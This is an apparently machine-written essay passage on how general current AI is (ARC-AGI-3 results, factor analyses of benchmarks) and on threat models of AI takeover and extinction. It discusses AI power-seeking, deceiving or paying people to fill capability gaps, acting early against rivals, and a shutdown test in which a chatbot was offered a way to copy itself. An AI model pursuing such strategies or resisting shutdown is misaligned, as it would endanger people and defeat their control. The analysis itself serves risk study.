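The total also depends heavily on how the abilities are weighted. If only knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted, GPT-5 would score 97%, and if only the three kinds of memory counted, it would score 27%. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system can score nine points for speed while remembering nothing between sessions, and doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a total can hide a severe weakness, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

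Henry Molaison's case makes Reynolds's question harder. After brain surgery in 1953, he could form almost no new conscious memories, yet he still scored above average on intelligence tests. He could reason about a wide range of subjects, but he could not have learned tax law. Whether his intelligence was still general depends on whether "general" refers to what a person can do now or to what they could learn.

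A score of 100% is also a demanding standard. Hendrycks and colleagues say it represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every area, so many graduates would presumably fall short. Scores from a sample of ordinary adults would make the 57% much easier to interpret.

The battery also measures breadth only by the range of areas in which a system does well. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that a system can do well on it without showing that it can cope with new conditions. A student who had crammed for exams in ten subjects might also get a high score.

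### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests that missing ability with small turn-based games that have no instructions, similar to the game that Dubey and colleagues stripped of its visual cues. Players have to find out what the controls do, work out what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. The games use no language and assume only basic notions that people acquire early, such as what an object is.

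The score depends on how many actions a player needs. As The Decoder explained when the test came out in March, each level's score is

(human actions / AI actions)²

so an AI that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1%. Only moves in the game count, and a model can think for as long as it likes between them. The human figure was at first the second-best of ten new players, but ARC Prize found that this rewarded lucky early guesses, as it explained in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The baseline is now the median among the people who completed the level. About 500 members of the public took part, and between them they could solve every game.

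In March the best AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to R&D World. The stricter baseline explains little of this low score, since doubling the number of human actions would only have quadrupled it. The table gives later scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, along with scores on ARC-AGI-2, an older test in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples of a pattern changing.

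| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

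The best models went from almost complete failure to almost complete success in about six months. Some smaller models do well on the older puzzles but still fail nearly every game, so a model can be good at inferring a rule from examples without being good at exploring.

ARC Prize studied the jump in September in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra, the largest version of GPT-6, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It invented a shorthand for each game, in which a short line might record which coloured parts to lengthen or shorten next, and in what order. Once a model had understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, though ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games. In Dubey's 2018 experiment, the learning program needed over a thousand times as many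 inputs as people did.

These results depend on the software that connects the model to the game. Under ARC Prize's standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down, and Astra scored 62.7%. With an adapter from OpenAI that also preserved its hidden reasoning, it scored 99.9%. The higher score is the fairer comparison with the human players, who could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, though ARC Prize thinks a true AGI should succeed with the standard setup. The Decoder reported that Chollet accepts such settings if they are available to every user and were not designed for the test.

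Astra's run with the adapter cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game. So the model used experience efficiently, but not computation. It had also trained on far more text than anyone could read, and perhaps on many similar games. This earlier training matters because Chollet's definition of intelligence compares learners with the same prior knowledge and practice.

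ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI. The games are small and closed, the same action always has the same effect, and somebody designed each one to have a solution. Still, AI systems learn these games faster than most people, which is evidence against the claim that they can't learn what their training didn't cover.

### One ability or many?

Researchers can also apply factor analysis, the method behind the *g* factor in people, to AI systems. They tabulate each model's score on each of several benchmarks, or standard tests. If the models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at law and programming, a single score per model accounts for most of the differences between them. The general factor is more dominant the larger the share of the variance this score accounts for, which in people is typically 40% to 60%.

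David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks for *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, although 58% of the entries were missing. All the correlations between benchmarks that he could calculate reliably were positive, averaging 0.82. He then looked at four benchmarks, covering knowledge, mathematics and programming, in successive periods.

| Period | Models | Share of the first factor |
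|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that AI companies at first all built ever larger models, so every ability improved together. Later they began to specialise, and some built models that reason at length before answering.

The fall from 92% to 64% is weaker evidence for this than it sounds, because the 64% figure comes from only four models. With four models and four benchmarks, even random scores would give the first factor a share of about 60% on average. Krakauer says he cannot confirm a second factor from so few models. When he added models one at a time without dropping earlier ones, the first factor's share never fell below 90%. His better evidence is a smaller fall, from 92% to 77%, on five benchmarks with seven models in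 each period. Part of that fall could come from the tests becoming too easy, since luck and small quirks account for more of the differences when every model scores near the top.

One factor still dominates in larger samples. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a July 2026 leaderboard with 12 benchmarks, including tests of paid professional work. Among the 96 model versions with complete scores, one component accounted for 79% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models. Earlier studies disagreed more. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reported a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance, whereas *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and predicting text. The *ADELE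 technical blog* attributes such disagreements mainly to changing sets of models and narrow choices of tests.

Much of the general factor reflects progress over time. In Zhu's data, a model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in its general score. Removing the effect of release dates lowered the factor's share of the variance shared across benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the margin of error included no fall. A single overall score still predicted about 77% of the variation in a work benchmark that Zhu had left out, and three factors raised this only to 81%.

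None of this measures how broad any particular model is. Suppose one model scores 60% in both mathematics and law, and another scores 70% in both. Their scores in the two subjects are perfectly correlated. If the first model's successor scores 95% in mathematics and 80% in law, and the second's scores 80% in mathematics and 95% in law, the general factor disappears, even though both successors are better at both subjects than either earlier model. When the general factor's share of the variation falls, models differ from one another in more ways, but every one of them could still be becoming broader.

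A large share doesn't prove breadth either. Factor analysis uses only the differences between models' scores, so it can't detect a weakness that all models share. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero for storing long-term memories. Factor analysis also misses any ability that has no benchmark.

Patterns in benchmark scores may help show how AI systems become broad. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, all the scores depend on one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and scores rise together only because customers want all of them. Besides a main component, general capability, Epoch found a smaller second one that mostly separated Anthropic's Claude models from the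 rest. The Claude models were good at using computers and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch took this as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and the other abilities had not fully kept up.

People's abilities also depend partly on what they practice, since practice in one field does little for others, yet people still become capable in many fields. If the same holds for AI, its gaps should shrink wherever developers think closing them is worth the money.

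### The case that AI has already matched human generality

In February 2026, *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), in which two philosophers, a linguist and a computer scientist argue that it does. They point out that we credit other people with general intelligence because of what they can do, without examining their brains first, and they ask for AI to be judged in the same way.

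Johnson's summary of Chen and colleagues' argument for the University of California describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest tier includes holding an ordinary conversation. GPT-4.5 had passed for human 73% of the time in a Turing test, more often than the humans did. The middle tier includes winning medals at academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues held that the best language models had reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the third would disqualify nearly all humans.

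They answer most objections by applying them to people. Language models make things up, but people have false memories. Models lack bodies, but Stephen Hawking did physics while almost completely paralysed. However, Hawking grew up with a healthy body, so his case is good evidence that a mind can remain intelligent without moving, but poor evidence that it could become intelligent that way.

Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that humans have general intelligence and set aside the view that nobody does. Their conclusion that current models are general therefore holds only to the extent that individual people are general. Goldfeder and colleagues could accept this and add that neither people nor models are general.

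*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical blog post, criticizes the article for moving from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they meant the same thing. The difference matters because a system could be broad and still fall well short of the definitions of AGI that compare it with skilled adults.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu responded in a revised version of *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025). They argue that a series of tests is only as good as the tests in it, and that a high score may mean the material was in the training data. They cited ARC-AGI-2, on which models that had mastered its predecessor scored only a few per cent. The best models now score about 95% on it, so it no longer supports their argument. Their worry is still reasonable for exams, whose questions often end up in training data, but less so for games that a model must explore for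 itself.

A more practical objection is that AI still can't do many things that almost anybody can. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* lists managing a project for more than a few days, learning from experience over months and running a vending machine while customers try to cheat it. Todd wrote it when GPT-5.4 was new, and some of these gaps have probably narrowed since. He also thinks the choice of word matters, because if people announce that AGI is already here and life goes on much as before, they may stop expecting the far larger changes that an AI able to do almost everything would bring.

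LeCun's objection is about the physical world. He often points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours and a ten-year-old can clear the table and load the dishwasher, while self-driving cars need far more training and household robots still struggle. The comparison somewhat understates the teenager's training, since 17 years of seeing and moving came before those 20 hours. The gap in ability is still real, but neither the ten-area battery nor ARC-AGI-3 would detect it, because both leave out physical skills.

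LeCun also argues that today's language models are not intelligent at all, because intelligence is shown by solving new problems without prior training, The Decoder reported in 2026. That claim is harder to defend after ARC-AGI-3, which comes about as close to his criterion as any existing test. In the same report, Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, said that he would probably have called current models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but that they still could not learn from experience.

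### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, take intelligence to be the ability to achieve many goals in many environments. They argue that there is no neutral way to list all the goals and environments and weight them, so any formula that gives an exact level of intelligence will have an equally plausible rival that gives a very different one. They therefore think much of this debate is based on a mistaken picture, in which AI climbs a ladder from narrow AI through the human level to superintelligence and the question is which rung it has reached.

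Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human abilities "familiar intelligence" because we know what to expect of them. We'd be astonished, for example, if someone who can solve differential equations couldn't count the chairs in a room. AI is likely to be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make. They conclude that neither an absurd mistake nor a brilliant result on one kind of test is enough by itself to show whether a system has general intelligence.

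People would also look strange to an outsider. We can't hold more than a few items in mind or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and we would do badly if a dolphin judged us by echolocation. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that other apes presumably have general intelligence too, so it is not obvious why humans should be the standard.

Even without a single scale, some comparisons are not arbitrary. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten areas of the battery, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. Chilson and Schwitzgebel likewise accept that a chess program is narrower than a person on almost any plausible measure. But when each side is clearly better at something, as with people and the best current models, the ranking can depend on the weights chosen.

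Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks that researchers lack good ways to measure machine cognition and should borrow from psychologists who study babies and animals, according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). One of her examples is a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner, whose posture changed when the horse had tapped its hoof the right number of times. A right answer can come from a different ability than the one the examiner meant to test, and this is especially hard to notice in a mind unlike our own.

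Recent models are about as strange as Chilson and Schwitzgebel predicted, doing well on some tests and badly on others. In November, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC Prize's older puzzles but only 2.6% on its new games.

Todd described the best models of early 2026 as having an equally odd mix of abilities. They knew more languages than any person and could complete programming tasks several hours long at an expert level. Yet they often failed at simple web navigation and couldn't finish Pokémon, a video game for children.

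One likely reason for this pattern is that some tasks give faster and clearer feedback than others. A computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run a program to see whether it works, so a model can practise such tasks millions of times and learn from each attempt. Organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, one of Todd's examples of what models did badly, can take weeks, and it may never be clear which decisions were good. If this is right, AI will remain weakest where success is slow or expensive to measure.

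## The argument that a partly general AI could threaten humanity

The best AI systems still have odd gaps, and a machine that fails at things most people can do may not seem like much of a threat. The argument that it could be one has four premises:

1. Humans came to dominate other species with intelligence that is general only to a limited degree.
2. An AI could match or exceed human breadth in the domains that confer power, such as science, engineering, strategy and persuasion.
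3. It could make up for its gaps by learning, building tools, using other AI systems, or paying or deceiving people.
4. Its aims could conflict with ours.

If all four are true, an AI with lasting gaps could threaten humanity, whether or not anyone would call it general. The likelihood of this is a separate question. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that nobody has a scientific way to calculate the odds of AI killing off humanity, and that people who estimate the chance of "doom" define it differently. Some mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. People might also survive but permanently lose control of their future. A gap that prevents an AI from causing one of these outcomes may not prevent it from causing another.

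### How humans came to dominate

Humans are not especially strong and don't have especially sharp teeth. In his essay *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) attributes our dominant position to our brains, which made complex societies and technology possible.

The dispute about whether human intelligence is general does not weaken this premise. If people are "ridiculously specialized", as LeCun says, then inventing nuclear weapons and driving other species to extinction took little generality.

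But the premise is a poor guide to what would happen if we built something more intelligent than ourselves. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith calls the comparison with other species "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled the fate of mice. Perhaps greater intelligence brings dominance only above some threshold, or only in combination with culture. In *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's book, one reader asked why human success should be attributed to general intelligence, when it might come from being better at storing and passing on information. The experiments with apes and toddlers did not settle this question, but it may matter less for AI, since AI systems can already learn from what people have written and can share what they know.

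Carlsmith thinks a more important difference is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people decide how to train and test an AI and what to connect it to. Human history therefore shows that limited generality can be enough for dominance, but not that a new kind of mind will dominate the old one.

### Which abilities bring power

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that AI need not be general to be powerful, which supports the second premise. They are writing about what researchers should try to build, and they distance themselves from "doomers", but their reasoning applies whatever the power is used for. If specialised human minds can found companies, design weapons and win elections, a specialised artificial mind might be able to as well.

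They could answer that many useful specialized AIs have no power over anybody. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein shapes but can't do anything with them. So the premise depends on which abilities an AI has, and several writers have tried to say which ones would be enough.

*Superintelligence 8* summarises the six "cognitive superpowers" that Bostrom's book lists. Carlsmith describes "APS" systems, which have advanced abilities, make plans and are strategically aware. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) calls an AI "prepotent" if it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and no group of people could stop it. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Kaj Sotala, 2018) describes "crucial capabilities", the particular skills that would let an AI do enormous damage. Yudkowsky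 and Soares write in *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* that superintelligence is "plausibly overkill" for causing human extinction.

| Account | What the AI needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Great superiority in skills such as improving its own intelligence, strategy, manipulating people, hacking, technological research or making money | All six skills at the start, since one may help it acquire others |
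| Carlsmith | To beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, to plan, and to understand what power would let it do | Human-level ability at everything |
| Critch and Krueger | An ability that makes it unstoppable, such as independent research, rapid replication or manipulating whole nations | Fully general reasoning, and perhaps goals |
| Sotala | Enough skill at something like manipulation, cyberwarfare or biological warfare | Superhuman ability in other areas |
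| Yudkowsky and Soares | To be clearly better overall than the smartest individuals | Superintelligence |

Bostrom's superpowers are relative to the abilities of others. An AI has a hacking superpower only if it is far better at breaking into computers than others are at defending them, so better security could remove the superpower without changing the AI. Sotala likewise notes that how skilled an AI must be at biological warfare to pose a major risk depends on the world's defences.

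Carlsmith's conditions exclude many impressive systems. AlphaGo plans, but it models only the game of Go. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it makes the plan to achieve its own objective. A strategically aware system could also predict, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. Carlsmith deliberately set a low bar, and says some systems that meet it might not be very threatening. He doubts that any single threshold of ability is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

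Critch and Krueger go further and put little weight on goals or planning. A virus can destroy an animal far more intelligent than itself, because it only has to get past the immune system. An AI might do the same to humanity if it copied itself and used up resources faster than people could respond. But the word "prepotent" describes an AI by its effect, so defining it doesn't show that such an AI is possible. That depends on whether research, replication or manipulation could make an AI unstoppable. Critch and Krueger's example of manipulation is the Holocaust, which Hitler's speeches and writings helped to bring about. The example shows how much harm persuasion can do, but Hitler also had a party, a police force and an army.

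Causing great damage doesn't always require exceptional ability. Sotala notes that someone of ordinary intelligence could start a third world war if they controlled a nuclear power's arsenal. An AI's access to weapons, money or infrastructure can therefore matter more than its test scores. Sotala also distinguishes a *decisive* strategic advantage, which is enough to dominate the world, from a *major* one, which is enough to threaten a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the chapter his post summarises, says that crucial capabilities could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and superintelligence.

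Yudkowsky and Soares give less support to the argument than the word "overkill" suggests. The AIs at the start of their book's takeover story are only slightly smarter than people, but they still outperform the most competent humans across a wide range of difficult tasks. An AI with serious gaps in its abilities might not meet that standard.

These accounts answer one common criticism. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a post on a philanthropy forum, criticizes Bostrom for using three different conceptions of intelligence, one of which treats it as a quantity on a single scale. Sotala replies that even if no such scale exists, an AI needs to be superhuman only in the dimensions that matter for the danger in question.

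### Plans that cross domains

Breadth makes an AI more dangerous because it allows plans that a narrower AI could not make. Suppose developers tell an AI to win a game of Go against a human champion. AlphaGo can only look for good moves. A broader AI might learn that its opponent is a person, that people play worse when they are tired, and that a ringing telephone wakes them. It could then use an internet calling service to ring the champion's hotel room at three in the morning.

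A champion who prepared only for what might happen on the board would have no defence against this plan. But the plan fails if the AI lacks any one of several kinds of knowledge. For example, an AI that knew about telephones but not about sleep would have no reason to call the champion.

In 2014 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, made a simple model of this trade-off in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. In the model, an AI has three abilities, social, spatial and scientific, each scored from 0 to 100. Its power is the product of the three scores, because a mind that is very weak in one area would tend to lose to a more balanced one. Armstrong supposes that three quite different AIs would take the same effort to build.

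| AI | Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Good at two things | 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Brilliant at one thing | 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

Weaknesses reduce an AI's power under the formula, but the most lopsided AI is still the most powerful. Armstrong concludes that the most dangerous AI might have minimal general intelligence and an overwhelming advantage in one narrow area.

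The minimum is essential because if either of the 5s were 0, the brilliant AI's power would also be 0. Improving a weak ability also helps far more than improving a strong one. Raising the AI's scientific score from 5 to 10 would double its power, whereas raising a social score from 95 to 100 would add only about 5%. In this model, an AI that wanted power would improve its weakest abilities first.

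Armstrong chose the scores to show what is possible, and the result would reverse if effort depended on the total of the three scores. An AI that scored 20, 5 and 5 would then take as much effort to build as the balanced AI, since both total 30, but it would have a power of 500 rather than 1,000. He suggests that a very high social ability might be fairly easy to build but hard to combine with other abilities. Nobody knows whether that is true of real systems.

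In the model, the combined power of specialists also depends on how well they work together. Armstrong imagines joining the social genius to a spatial genius to form a mind that scores only 21, 21 and 5. Its power would be 2,205, slightly less than either had alone. If the pair instead kept their best scores of 100, 100 and 5, their power would be 50,000. One commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that even a purely narrow AI becomes the dangerous kind once a person works with it, because the person provides the general intelligence.

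### Filling the gaps

An AI could deal with a gap in its abilities in several ways. It could practise, as the best models now do when they learn an unfamiliar game. Bostrom suggests that an AI that is very good at AI research could build itself the social skills it lacks. Commenters on *Superintelligence 8* also suggested that an AI that is good at hacking or business could get money to pay human researchers, and that a very persuasive AI might get their help without paying.

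An example with invented odds shows how much these substitutes could matter. Suppose a plan needs five abilities, and an AI has a 50% chance of possessing each one, independently of the others. Its chance of having all five is

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

or about 3%. Now suppose that whenever it lacks an ability, it has an 80% chance of finding a substitute, such as a hired expert. Its chance of managing each part of the plan rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and its chance of managing all five is

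0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

or about 59%. The AI itself is no more capable than before, but its chance of success is about 19 times as high.

Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so their abilities are not independent. If the five abilities always came together, the AI would have a 50% chance of having them all without any substitutes. But using substitutes is risky. A hired chemist, for example, might ask questions or call the police. If every use of a substitute had a 10% chance of exposing the plan, the 59% chance would fall to about 47%.

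Some gaps are also much harder to fill than others. An AI that can't fold laundry can pay somebody to do it, but one that can't keep track of a project for more than a few days, or can't tell when people are lying to it, will struggle to manage the people it pays. An AI would rely on learning, planning and communicating to make up for its other weaknesses, so a serious weakness in any of these three might well make its plans fail. Such weaknesses are a better reason for reassurance than a long list of things that AI gets wrong, and Todd's list of what models did badly in early 2026 included some of them.

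An AI sometimes lacks information rather than ability. However intelligent it was, it could not reliably guess a stranger's password on the first attempt from a record of their chats. Developing a new weapon would probably require experiments, which take time, can go wrong and may attract attention. Some sceptics expect every plan for world domination to include steps like these. If so, the plans would be difficult even for a superintelligence, so this objection has little to do with gaps in ability.

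The objection also assumes that the AI has to work in secret. Sotala lists reasons why people might voluntarily give an AI freedom and resources: competition between companies, crime or terrorism, ethical beliefs about AI, confidence that it is safe, or desperation, for example when someone is close to death. An AI could even remain officially limited to giving advice. If its advice to a company had never been wrong, employees might follow it rather than risk their jobs. Such an AI would hardly need to deceive anyone, because the staff would already be doing whatever it couldn't do itself.

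### Rivals

Critics argue that a single broad AI, even a capable one, would have to compete with specialised companies, armies and AI systems that were each better at their own work. Similarly, the winner of an Olympic triathlon would lose a relay race against a team made up of the best swimmer, the best cyclist and the best runner. The AI's power would depend on how its abilities compared with everyone else's. It would have to be close to the best at strategy, research, persuasion and computer security all at once, and hardly any human is in the top 0.1% at even two of these.

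The comparison with individual humans is the weaker part of this objection. Adults usually improve in one or two fields at a time, while a new AI model is often better than its predecessor at nearly everything. An AI also does not need to be the best at everything to gain power, just as the leader of a coup does not need to be the country's best soldier, economist and speaker.

A more serious problem for the argument is that people and other AI systems could together outperform a dangerous AI. For this to work, people would have to notice what the AI was doing and agree to stop it, and the other AI systems would have to be willing and able to help. If a thousand trustworthy and equally capable systems were watching for each rogue one, making all of them more powerful would not give the rogue an advantage.

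Specialised AIs might also be a threat when combined. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend building the strongest possible specialists and combining them into larger systems where necessary. Critch and Krueger count any collection of automated decision-makers as an AI system, so such a combination could be prepotent even if none of its members were general. Some sceptics think such a system would be easier to control than a single mind, because people could replace the program that coordinates it. That seems right as long as people can tell that something is wrong and can still replace the program.

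Competition might also make AIs act sooner. Suppose an AI estimates that it has a 10% chance of seizing power now, but only a 1% chance next year, when a stronger rival will exist. If its only goal is power, it should try now. Most such attempts would fail, and each failure would give people a reason to tighten security, fund research or ban the kind of AI responsible. Sceptics see this as a likely route to safety. Sotala agrees that AIs might act early, but points out that a failed attempt could still kill hundreds of millions of people and could damage the institutions needed to control the next AI.

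### Would an AI want power?

An AI could be capable of taking power without wanting to. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) splits the premise about conflicting aims into two claims: that some capable AI systems will develop goals that conflict with human goals, and that some of those systems will seek power to achieve their goals.

LeCun has argued against the idea of power-hungry AI for years. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, and gave some an impulse to dominate others. AI never had to evolve, they argue, so it has no such instincts. *The Selfish Machine* quotes LeCun: "In AI, intelligence and survival are decoupled". According to The Decoder's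 *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*, he has also said that even among humans the smartest are not the most dominant, and that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss.

His point about companies is true, but it compares people with other people, whose abilities are fairly similar. The best engineer may well work for a less intelligent manager, but chimpanzees, whose abilities differ much more from those of humans, do not manage people.

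LeCun's critics also reply that an AI could seek power without any instinct for it. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so a system that plans well might seek them. Similarly, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise that it needs to survive.

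The article criticizes Hinton's evidence, a test in which a chatbot faced shutdown. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs. They then gave it a company email explaining that it was being replaced because the company no longer wanted this, along with details of how it might copy itself to another server. This setup is a good reason to doubt Hinton's remark that such systems "want to survive like we do". But it doesn't refute his argument, which requires only that an AI have a goal and understand what would get in the way. The test doesn't show how often an AI would behave like this without being told that its goal mattered more than anything else.

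Wanting some power is also different from wanting to take it from everybody. Most people want money because it helps them get other things, yet hardly anyone tries to own all the wealth in the world. An AI that wants to make a reasonable number of paperclips by Friday doesn't need the whole planet's resources. To threaten humanity, an AI would probably need a goal it could always achieve better with more power, or some reason to treat human control as an obstacle.

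Carlsmith's version requires only that some systems, in some of the situations they encounter, seek power in harmful ways that nobody intended, and that people fail to correct them. It doesn't assume that an AI tries to maximise anything or has long-term goals. In 2021 he put the chance that such power-seeking would lead to an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, an estimate he called "highly-unstable", and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Someone can therefore take the danger seriously and still think that the argument probably fails at some step.

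LeCun also expects engineers to solve the problem. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he predicted in 2025 that future AI systems would pursue set objectives within built-in guardrails and so be safe by construction, and he compared the risk to that of flying. Guardrails that always worked would defeat the argument. But LeCun's proposal is for a different kind of AI from today's language models, which in his view are "simply not a path to human-level intelligence", as French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reported in 2026. It does not make existing AI agents safe, since most of them run on language models. Aeroplanes also became safe partly because investigators could study crashes and fix their causes, which would not be possible after a permanent loss of control of AI.

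An AI could also harm people without recognising any conflict with them. Critch and Krueger point out that humans need oxygen, clean water and complex food, and can live only within narrow limits of temperature, air pressure and radiation, whereas machines can work on the seabed and on Mars. If an unstoppable AI changed the Earth for its own purposes, it might easily push conditions beyond what we can survive as a side effect. They compare an arbitrary AI of this kind to an arbitrary planet, which would most likely be deadly to us. However, developers don't choose AI systems at random, and a system that ignored its users' needs would have trouble finding customers. Critch and Krueger accept that the danger depends on how much effort people put into preventing it.

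### Extinction is hard to bring about

Some people doubt that even a hostile and very capable AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, studied this with an engineer and a mathematician, and described the results in a 2025 Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

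Nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, but people are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to reach them all. The warheads couldn't irradiate all usable farmland either, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

A pandemic was more plausible. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, it would have to kill about 99.99994%. The team concluded that a combination of diseases could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

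Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, would be enough to make the whole planet uninhabitable, which ordinary climate change would not do.

Vermeer and colleagues found that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
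- It would have to control the physical systems involved, such as chemical factories or the means to launch weapons.
- It would have to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
- It would have to keep going without people, because finishing the job would take further action after society had started to collapse.

An AI that lacked any one of these would fail. Vermeer still thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident, and concludes that it is "not absurd" to say that AI could one day kill us all.

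The study is good evidence that extinction would be much harder to cause than many stories about AI suggest. But it covers only three familiar threats, and an AI that was good at research might find others. Critch and Krueger would also dispute that an AI would have to aim at extinction to cause it, since people have wiped out many species without meaning to. Vermeer replies, in effect, that none of his scenarios could happen by accident. He is probably right while people are still in charge, because they could find and close the factories. But if people had already lost control, an AI might keep producing a deadly gas because it didn't care about the effects.

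The hardest of the four requirements for an AI with gaps may be managing without people. Someone or something would have to repair power stations, replace broken computer chips and dig up raw materials, and robots still struggle with housework. This gap offers much less protection against the other outcomes. Vermeer's team deliberately left out disasters that fall short of extinction, and a nuclear war that some people survived would still be among the worst events in history. The gap also would not prevent an AI from taking control, because depending on human workers would give it a good reason to keep them alive but not to let them make the decisions.

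## What speed and numbers add

An AI that reasons no better than a person might still be dangerous if it thought much faster, or if thousands of copies worked at once. With speed or numbers, an AI with gaps in its abilities could make up for some of them by trying again and again, and could finish before people had time to respond.

In his 2014 book, Bostrom called a system that can do everything a human mind can, but much faster, a "speed superintelligence". At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Physical events would seem so slow that a teacup falling from a table would appear to take more than an hour to reach the floor. Bostrom treated a large group of minds that work well together as a separate kind of superintelligence, and the two kinds have different strengths.

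### Speed, copies and sharing

Faster thought helps most with a long chain of reasoning in which each step needs the result of the one before. If a proof takes a mathematician 1,000 hours of such steps, a mind 100 times as fast could finish it in 10 hours. A hundred mathematicians working at normal speed would still need 1,000 hours, because only one of them could work at a time.

Extra copies of an AI help when the work splits into independent parts, such as checking a million lines of software for security holes. Raising and educating a human engineer takes more than twenty years, while a company can start another copy of an AI engineer whenever it has a spare computer. Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, pointed out in *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* (2023) that copying the software is free, but somebody has to pay for the hardware. A company might also prefer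 to use that hardware to train a better AI.

Copies can also share what they find. Suppose each of 10,000 workers writes one page of results and then reads everybody else's. At two minutes a page, a person would need more than eight working weeks to read them all. An AI that reads a page in two seconds would need about five and a half hours. Copies could share even more if a developer trained the next version on all their work.

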